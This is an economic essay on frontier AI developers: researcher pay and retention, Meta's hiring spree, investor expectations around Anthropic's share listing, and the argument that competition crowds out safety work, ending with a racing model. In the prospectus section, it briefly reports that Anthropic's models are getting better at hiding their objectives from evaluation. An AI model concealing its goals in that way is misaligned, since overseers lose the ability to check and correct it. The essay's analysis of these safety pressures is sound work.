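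Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that it is not irrational for Meta to spend a few billion dollars more on people who can use its hardware well. A typical software start-up spends 70–80% of its money on salaries, but Meta planned to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that pay for top researchers was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment". The comparison shows that Meta can afford such pay, but a researcher's worth to the company depends on how much that person improves its use of its chips.

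Actual pay should usually be well below the limit, as a continuation of the example shows.

| Assumption | Remaining value to the employer |
|---|---|
| The idea saves 1% of a $10 billion budget | $100 million |
| Four people share the credit equally | $25 million |
| Half the saving overlaps with other improvements | $12.5 million |
| The employer would have got the idea from a rival after six months | $6.3 million |

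Two ideas that each save 1% may together save less than 2% if they remove some of the same waste. Ideas also spread through gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. An employer that expects to learn an idea soon anyway has less reason to pay for the person who had it.

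The last three reductions are illustrative, but the result is within the range Ng gives. He says many people who trained models were earning $5 million to $10 million a year before Meta raised its offers.

An employer might also offer more than the limit. If a developer can't get more chips at any price, saving 1% of its compute is worth more than what that compute cost. A new employee may know which expensive experiments failed at a rival, and may attract former colleagues. The formula leaves out these benefits and assumes that the employer can predict the gain before it makes the offer.

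Pay is still a large cost for the developers. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That figure covers all staff, not just researchers, and equals about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those months.

### Why slightly better researchers earn far more

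Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, most researchers at frontier developers around $1 million, and the best-known ones over $30 million. Pay can differ this much even if the best researchers are not hundreds of times better than the others.

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small advantage in ability can bring a very large advantage in pay. This can happen when one person's work can reach a huge market and several weaker performers can't replace a better one. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of people, whereas a plumber has to do each repair separately. AI research looks more like singing, because a better training method can improve a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

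The second condition depends on compute. Epoch AI imagines a developer that can run only ten large experiments at once. An excellent researcher learns something useful from three of them and a very good one from two. If the ten experiments cost $1 billion in total, each useful result costs $333 million with the first researcher and $500 million with the second. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two experiments.

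People with different backgrounds might learn from different experiments, in which case a larger team could partly replace a star researcher. A second star would also add less than the first if both had the same ideas. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is no good measure of a researcher's quality and that developers may misjudge how much it matters. In a bidding contest, the employer that most overestimates a candidate is likely to win. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* compares such hires with film stars like Johnny Depp, who earned $20 million for *The Lone Ranger*, on which Disney lost $160 million.

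### Meta's recruiting campaign

In June 2025, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg then personally approached researchers at rival companies. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years, including compensation for shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers.

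Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg called reports of nine-figure signing bonuses "inaccurate", according to Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay*. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because a package worth $300 million over four years need not include a large signing bonus. Zuckerberg said recruits came mainly for the number of chips per researcher and the chance to build a new laboratory. He had an obvious reason to say so, but access to compute does make a researcher's skills more valuable.

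Meta hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI in July 2025. Ruoming Pang, who had led the development of Apple's models, accepted a package from Meta reportedly worth more than $200 million. Meta also hired at least seven members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had left Thinking Machines for OpenAI earlier that year, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

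Several recruits soon left. Pang went to OpenAI after seven months, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). If $200 million had vested evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million of it. Ethan Knight also joined OpenAI after a few weeks at Meta, and Avi Verma backed out before starting. Meta also lost longtime employees, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly criticised Wang's lack of research experience.

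Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down an offer from Meta in 2025 but joined the company that October. Press reports put the offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September 2026 that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models.

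Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Meta created the laboratory. The wider Muse family followed in September. By Meta's own account, the laboratory reached the frontier in a little over a year, despite starting late. It is unclear how much the recruits contributed to this, because Meta was also buying far more compute. The departures show that high pay didn't ensure that researchers stayed long, but a researcher who stays only until a model is finished may still be worth the money.

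### Keeping staff

Developers usually pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in stages as long as they stay. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, vest over four years. At the end of June 2026, the company had $26.8 billion of stock-based pay still to record as an expense, NDTV Profit reported. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people in September, according to thezvi, so this averages about $5 million each, though the actual amounts must vary enormously.

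A rival can remove this reason to stay by paying for the shares a recruit gives up, as Meta did. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, arguing that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. His decision also saved money, since a developer that matches one offer has to expect similar requests from its other employees.

OpenAI responded in August 2025 by promising special cash awards to about a thousand researchers and engineers, according to press reports. The awards, paid over two years and worth millions of dollars to some recipients, gave people a reason to stay. In December, OpenAI also reportedly dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, which made joining less risky.

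Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so developers also arrange sales for staff. In 2025, Anthropic let employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Such sales reward people for staying, but can also make some rich enough to leave. Anthropic's stock market listing has a similar effect on a larger scale, and the company can no longer attract recruits with the prospect of going public.

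California, where most of the American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Companies can still try to protect their ideas by restricting what researchers publish. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers in 2025, but Zeki's researchers think its tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to the scientists it wanted to keep.

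Even a very large payment does not guarantee that a researcher will stay. Google rehired Noam Shazeer through its license-and-hire deal with Character.AI, and he became a leader of the Gemini project. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

### Leaving to start a company

The best-known researchers can also raise money for their own companies. David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion, Nolan reported. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. LeCun founded AMI Labs, which is trying a different approach from the main developers' large language models.

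Employers bidding for specialist researchers have to compete with what those researchers might earn as founders. Thinking Machines had about 130 employees in April 2026 and a valuation of $12 billion, or about $92 million per employee. Investors were presumably paying largely for the team, so they bore some of the loss when its members left for Meta.

These companies take experienced people away from frontier developers, but most can't yet compete with them. Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion would last about ten days at the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A founder who wants to train the largest models will need much more money, a rich partner, or a method that uses far less compute.

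### When staff overrule the board

Scarcity raises researchers' pay and also gives them power over their employers. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board.

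OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't have replaced nearly the whole staff. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. A single researcher with the same complaint would have had much less influence.

The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation early in the year, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

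The letter doesn't show how much this mattered. Employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that gave few reasons, fear that the company would collapse, or reluctance to be among the few who refused. More than nine in ten signed, so comparing those who had many shares to sell with those who had few would reveal little. Signing also didn't require anyone to resign, so it is impossible to know how many would actually have gone to Microsoft.

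A more cautious board would have faced the same staff and the same Microsoft offer, so the staff's power came from their situation, even if their motives were mixed. That power need not always favour speed, since researchers who want more safety work can also threaten to leave, and some have resigned. But *Pathways to AGI* finds that safety-minded people are more likely to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people tend to stay at OpenAI or return to it. If so, their departures weaken the group inside the company that would support a delay. Paying employees in shares adds to the pressure against delay, because they lose money if a delay lowers the company's value.

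### Whether AI will end the shortage

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

In thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to use its best model for research as soon as it can, even before releasing it to customers.

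If Claude did its 26% share of the work without taking any human time, researchers would have 74% of their former work left and could complete projects 1.35 times as fast, provided they had enough chips. If progress depended equally on research work and compute, and compute stayed the same, it would be only about 1.16 times as fast (the square root of 1.35). Supervising Claude would reduce the gain further, as would running it on chips that could have run experiments. A 26% share therefore would not make research 26% cheaper or replace a quarter of the staff.

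There is little sign so far that developers need fewer people. In April 2026, before most of the increase Anthropic reported, Epoch AI judged the gains from AI in AI research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Anthropic has grown from just over 800 employees in the spring of 2025 to about 5,300, though many of them don't do research. In June 2026 it also recruited John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, from DeepMind. Across large technology companies, SignalFire found that hiring had fallen less in engineering than in design, product management or marketing.

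AI could even widen the pay gap at first. Epoch AI expects researchers with good intuition to become more productive as they direct large numbers of AI systems. Junior staff may struggle, because AI can already do many of the routine tasks they used to learn from. SignalFire warns that companies that stop training beginners could lack experienced leaders in five to ten years. Frontier developers that did the same would worsen the current scarcity, unless AI systems had learned to choose experiments well by then.

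That could happen sooner than one would expect from present salaries. If Rosen's theory explains most of the pay gap, the best researchers are only somewhat better than their colleagues, and an AI system that can match an ordinary frontier researcher may be close to matching the best. Experienced people would then lose much of their bargaining power, and a threat like the one in November 2023 would put less pressure on a board that controlled the chips and could keep training models without the staff.

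## What investors expect and how it reaches decisions

Researchers paid in shares gain or lose with a developer's valuation, as its investors do. Part of that valuation is growth that investors expect and have already paid for. These investors earn an ordinary return if the company grows as fast as they expected, and lose money if it grows more slowly, even if that growth is very fast by other standards. According to thezvi, when early figures showed that Anthropic's revenue had risen by 45% in three months, bets on prediction markets implied that the company's value had fallen by about 4%.

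An investor expectation isn't binding and may be unstated, but when a company falls short of one, its share price drops. An instruction, by contrast, comes from someone entitled to give it, such as a board that orders a chief executive to release a model. A contractual condition ties a payment to a particular event, like the performance targets attached to $20 billion of Google's investment in Anthropic. A forecast is a statement about the future that turns out right or wrong. Because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, its public shareholders can't give the company instructions, but they can sell their shares.

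### How much growth a price implies

A rough formula converts a price into the revenue that would justify it:

revenue needed = value today × (1 + required return)^years ÷ later value per dollar of revenue

Buyers paid $83 a share in November, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, so buyers paid 43 times revenue. Suppose they want a return of 12% a year, and that in five years the market values Anthropic at eight times revenue. A company that kept 30% of its revenue as profit and sold for 27 times profit would be worth about eight times revenue.

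1. $1.5 trillion growing at 12% a year becomes $2.64 trillion after five years.
2. Dividing by eight gives revenue of $330 billion a year.
3. That is 9.4 times $35 billion, which means growth of 57% a year.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $330 billion | 57% |
| Required return of 8% | $275 billion | 51% |
| Required return of 15% | $377 billion | 61% |
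| Later value of 12 times revenue | $220 billion | 44% |
| Later value of 5 times revenue | $529 billion | 72% |
| 2% more shares each year, to pay staff | $365 billion | 60% |
| Starting value of $2 trillion | $441 billion | 66% |
| Ten years instead of five | $582 billion | 32% |

The multiple of revenue at which the company is later valued matters most and is the hardest number to know. It depends on profit margins, which depend in turn on whether cheap followers keep prices down. The growth rates look less extreme when measured from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized at $67.8 billion. Revenue would then have to grow 37% a year to reach $330 billion.

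Other estimates are similar. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* cites an analysis in which a share price of about $121 requires roughly $1 trillion of revenue within a decade. The formula gives about $850 billion. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic's owners were hoping for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. If Anthropic met that forecast, it would then need to grow around 20% a year to reach $330 billion on time.

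Anthropic needs about $194 billion of revenue a year to break even on its compute commitments from late 2027 to 2030. It could earn that much and pay all its bills, but still disappoint the investors who bought at $83.

Under the formula, the cost of a delay also depends mostly on what investors infer from it. If Anthropic reached the same revenue six weeks later than planned, its value today would be about 1.3% lower, a loss of roughly $20 billion. But if investors took the delay as a sign that revenue would grow by 52% a year instead of 57%, the value would fall by 14%, or about $210 billion.

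### How a price reaches a decision

Investor expectations affect a developer's decisions most directly through its next sale of shares. A developer that raises $50 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.5 trillion gives up 3.2% of the company, and at half that valuation it gives up 6.3%. The difference matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI needs outside money much sooner.

Investor expectations also reach decisions through pay, because founders and staff hold shares. Anthropic's seven founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. If the price fell by a tenth, the founders, who decide when to release a model, would lose about $15 billion on paper. For other staff, the price affects how attractive a rival's offer looks. An engineer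 with $5 million of unvested shares at $126 each would have $3.3 million if the price returned to $83, and Anthropic would have to grant about 50% more shares to make up the difference.

Lenders, by contrast, mainly press a company for steady income. They earn the same interest whether revenue doubles or quadruples, so they have little reason to want a risky release and good reason to fear a disaster. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, the level that many pension funds and insurers require for most of the debt they hold. Amodei told CNBC that he hoped Anthropic would reach investment grade. On $35 billion of borrowing, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save $350 million a year.

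A listed company also has to publish its results every quarter, and any of these reports can disappoint investors. Anthropic has tried to lower their expectations in advance by warning that its growth will slow.

Private developers face this scrutiny too. In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. OpenAI is private, but shares in Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8% that day, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Those companies sell chips that OpenAI's growth is supposed to pay for, and Nvidia and AMD also have financial ties to it. OpenAI's investors and suppliers therefore have public shareholders to satisfy.

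Customers may also treat a high valuation as a sign that a developer will survive. A bank that builds its software around Claude wants Anthropic to exist in five years, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. This effect is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and a customer could learn more about a developer's chances of survival from its cash balance.

### Anthropic's share sale

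In late September, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A month later, press estimates ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic first offered the shares at $70 to $78, which implied a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, then settled on $83 after strong demand. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest such sale on record.

The total later rose above $93 billion through an option to sell extra shares, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and three other technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale. If all this money went to Anthropic, the company has closer to $250 billion than to the $211 billion implied by the main sale alone.

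Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just over $97, on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows. The shares then dropped below the offer price. The later prices in the table come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. The last two columns use the share count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation and the worked example's assumptions.

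| Date | Share price | Value of Anthropic | Revenue needed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $330 billion |
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | $444 billion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | $294 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion | $424 billion |
| Close, 4 December | $126.00 | $2.3 trillion | $502 billion |

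Press reports put the company's value on 4 December at $1.66 trillion because they left out options and restricted shares.

The revenue needed to justify the share price rose by more than $200 billion in nine days, although Anthropic's business can hardly have changed that much. Part of the earlier fall came from general worries about AI spending and an alleged spy plot against Nvidia. Analysts' target prices varied almost as widely, from $90 at HSBC to $181.90 at Singular Research, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

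A manager can't plan around a target that moves this much. Investors' general expectations are clearer, though they differ. Bill Gunderson of GCG Advisory Partners, quoted by The Korea Times, said that Anthropic has "got to get to profitability soon", while anyone who pays $126 a share is counting on years of rapid growth. Spending less on research could please Gunderson but disappoint the others.

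### What Anthropic told investors about safety and delay

About 94 pages of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted roughly 80 such pages in an earlier draft, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus.

Anthropic told investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also wrote that it might discover some abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company's models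 are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline".

Anthropic was franker about competition than companies usually are. Wang and Soni reported that it said customers' use of its products, and so its revenue, depended on new models, and that it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It described safety work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said that computing, talent and safety compete for limited funds. It also said it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and made clear that it would not slow the frontier on its own.

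These passages come close to a developer's own statement of the pressure, but a prospectus is hard to interpret as evidence. American law makes a company liable for materially false statements in a prospectus, even unintentional ones, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. A warning that Anthropic may lack time to test a model therefore doesn't show that it has ever lacked time. The same liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the link between new models and revenue. The warnings may even make caution easier, since shareholders who read that safety might cost money can't easily claim later that the company misled them.

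Amodei's message on the day of the listing was much firmer than the prospectus. He refused to bend to pressure and promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as Hindustan Times reported. The two documents can both be true, because a developer that works on several models at once can hold one back and still release others regularly. But Anthropic itself judges when it is confident, and the prospectus describes what the company expects to lose if that takes a long time. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another reservation in the prospectus: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

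### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 but said it might wait to go public, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The New York Times reported the same month that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. Three unnamed sources told the newspaper that Altman had called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to a summary in The Decoder, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). His advisers were worried about volatile markets and about SpaceX, whose shares had dropped from $202 to $153 soon after its own listing. The report sent shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, down 13% in a day.

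In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company "will be a public company in 2027", though she left room for an earlier date. In September, Altman told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) states in its headline that markets did not cause the delay.

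OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing three months before Altman mentioned safety, which suggests that safety wasn't the original reason. It may still have been the deciding one, since OpenAI didn't list even after private investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, well above the reported minimum. But public investors might have valued it lower, and the reported revenue shortfall would have made late 2026 a bad time to sell shares anyway.

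Whatever the reason, OpenAI could afford to choose. It had raised $122 billion in March, and Friar described a listing as "another fundraise".

### What happens at listed companies

Alphabet and Meta have reported to public shareholders for years. Alphabet's shares fell by about 11% in after-hours trading in October 2026, after it reported heavy spending and a smaller profit than analysts had expected. Meta's fell by 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after it raised its spending forecast and warned that spending would grow faster. Three months later, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025, but this time it also forecast higher revenue than analysts expected, and its shares rose by about 10%.

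Companies publish all their news at once, so we can't isolate the effect of spending from these reactions. But the reactions are consistent with investors accepting huge AI budgets when revenue is growing fast enough to pay for them. If so, a manager who wants a larger budget next year has a reason to turn research into products this year.

Research on ordinary listed companies gives better evidence that such reactions change decisions. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005) and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. Separately, 78% said they would give up value for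 smoother earnings, though most would give up only a little.

The executives described hypothetical choices, and only about a tenth of those approached replied. Most worked for companies that investors judged on profit, whereas investors judge Anthropic and OpenAI largely on growth. An executive who needs a few more cents of profit per share cuts work that brings in no money that quarter, which could include safety work, but may also postpone a new project. The survey is therefore decent evidence that investors' targets can lead companies to cut safety budgets, but much weaker evidence that those targets speed up releases.

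Companies that go public differ from those that don't, which makes the effect of listing hard to measure. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) addresses this problem by studying American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, including some that withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls in the weeks after they file, and a market fall has little to do with the quality of one company's research. Bernstein used those falls to separate the effect of listing from the existing differences between companies.

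Going public reduced the quality of a company's later patents, measured by citations from other patents, by about 40% compared with staying private. The number of patents hardly changed. Inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less important work. The company also bought more technology from outside.

Anthropic may lose researchers in the same way. But patents from before 2003 are a poor guide to AI research, which developers mostly keep secret or publish as papers. Bernstein also measured the originality of research, not the safety of products. The companies he studied generally lacked a founder-controlled share structure like Anthropic's, which should protect managers from being replaced, though not from a falling share price.

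### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI system more capable than people. They announced that under their business model, "safety, security, and progress" would all be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". If investors always forced companies to release products, this one should have struggled to raise money.

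Some investors will fund a well-known researcher for years without a product. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. Its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia. By late 2025, it had released no model and had no revenue.

The investors still paid for growth. If they bought in at a $32 billion valuation and wanted a return of 30% a year, a normal target for such a risky investment, the company would need about $15 billion of annual revenue after five years, assuming it was then valued at eight times revenue. The company has put off the point at which investors can check its progress, so until then they have no quarterly results to be disappointed by.

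Scarce talent and training costs put pressure on the company sooner than investors did. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company. At the rate Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, $3 billion would cover about four weeks of compute. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap with larger developers is smaller than it looks, because they use much of their compute to serve customers.

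In the same interview he said that the company might not go straight to superintelligence, because the work might take too long and because there was value in letting the public see powerful AI before it became much more powerful. Neither reason was a demand from investors. But the company would find it harder to stay insulated from such demands if it began to sell products. Its early years test investors' patience with a small research laboratory, not with a developer that has customers and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

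### When investors want caution

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

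*Anthropic Aktie* attributes part of the rise to investors who saw the delay as a sign of strength. But on the same day, the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the shares. An analyst also predicted strong revenue growth that day. By the earlier calculation, a six-week delay should lower the company's value by about 1.3%, and the share price moved by more than that on four of the five trading days that week. The rise therefore can't show that investors liked the delay, though it makes it hard to argue that they were alarmed.

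Investors had reacted differently in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed. Dagens PS reported that AI shares fell sharply. Chipmakers and data-centre companies would lose orders in a general slowdown, but they would lose hardly any if one developer started a training run six weeks late.

The strong demand for Anthropic's shares is similarly ambiguous. Buyers knew about the September essay and had access to the risk warnings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had also suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a public purpose. But Amodei made his listing-day promise after buyers had committed their money. Index funds, which buy whatever joins an index, could account for up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an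 estimate in The Korea Times. Other buyers may not have believed that Anthropic would slow down enough to hurt its revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated the possibility that stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases as an investment risk, and advised investors to check for it.

Even investors who care only about money have a reason to want safety work. Suppose a six-week delay for safety work costs 1.3% of Anthropic's value, and a serious accident, with the resulting lawsuits and lost customers, would cost half. The delay would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an accident by at least 2.6 percentage points. Anthropic has told investors that it might not find insurance for a catastrophe, in which case they would bear the loss themselves.

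Shareholders have a limited interest in caution because they can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave shareholders no worse off than anybody else, and they couldn't protect themselves from it by selling. The share price can therefore reward a developer for preventing accidents that would damage the company, but offers little reward for preventing harm beyond the company's value.

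## The argument that competition reduces safety work

A developer that would bear only part of the damage from an accident has too little reason to prevent it, and competition may weaken that reason further. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A developer that falls behind its rivals loses customers, staff and funding.
2. Funders and staff favour developers that show regular progress.
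3. Some safety work costs time, compute or capability.
4. A developer doesn't bear the whole loss if its model does harm.

If all four hold, a developer does less safety work than it would choose if its rivals had to do the same amount. This conclusion follows even if executives aren't careless, but it doesn't establish how much safety work would be best for society.

Rising costs mainly support the first premise, because a developer owes most of its compute payments whether or not its customers stay. Much of the support for the second comes from the expectations of investors and of researchers who are paid in shares. Scarce talent supports the first three, because researchers can leave a developer that lags or stops making progress, and the people who could test a model thoroughly are often the ones who could help build the next one. None of the three pressures explains why a developer escapes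 part of the loss from harm. That depends on the law and on how large the harm could be.

### A decision about testing

Suppose six more weeks of tests would cost $50 million in staff and chips and would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would do $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $100 billion. If the developer waits and its rivals don't, it loses $2 billion of profit to them. It gains from running the tests only if

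reduction in risk × its own loss > direct cost + profit lost to rivals

| Situation | Benefit to the developer | Cost to the developer | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't wait | $1 billion | $2.05 billion | No |
| Rivals must run the same tests | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | Yes |
| The tests cause no delay | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | Yes |
| The developer bears all the damage, but rivals don't wait | $5 billion | $2.05 billion | Yes |

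The $2 billion is a loss to the developer but mostly not to society, because its rivals earn the money instead. Even full liability would not always make it worthwhile for a developer to test alone. If the tests reduced the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, a developer liable for all the damage would gain $1 billion from testing, less than the $2 billion it would lose.

### Objections to the premises

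Competition could increase the safety work that customers notice and still reduce the rest. Customers pay for reliability, so a careful developer might not fall behind. A bank that builds its software on a model, for example, wants the model to follow instructions and protect the bank's data, and may wait for one that does this better. But reliability and safety only partly overlap. Customers soon notice wrong answers but can hardly judge how well a developer tested for rare failures. They also have little reason to pay to protect strangers, such as patients at a hospital that someone attacks with the model's help.

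Safe Superintelligence raised money from funders who don't need regular progress, but that money wouldn't pay for a frontier developer's compute for long. The premise that developers must show regular progress to keep their funding is strongest for OpenAI, which needs outside money soonest, and weaker for Anthropic and Alphabet.

Much safety work also improves the product. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it more helpful as well as better at refusing dangerous requests. Security against model theft protects the developer's investment. For work like this, the safety tax (the time, money or capability a developer gives up to make a model safer) can be zero or negative, and a developer has a commercial reason to do the work whatever its rivals do. The argument requires only that some safety work has a positive tax. Examples include tests for dangerous abilities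 that no customer wants, safeguards that also turn away legitimate users, and delays during which a finished model earns nothing. If the argument is right, competition should affect the mix of safety work as well as the amount, so a growing safety budget wouldn't refute it.

Liability and reputation make a developer bear some of the harm it causes, but only up to the value of the company. They are weak incentives to prevent damage that nobody can trace to a particular model or that appears only years later. A scandal at one developer may also reduce trust in all of them, in which case its rivals bear part of the harm.

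### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal version of the argument appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
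- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have a high e without disliking its rivals. If it would lose customers, staff and funding by coming second, the three pressures raise its e.

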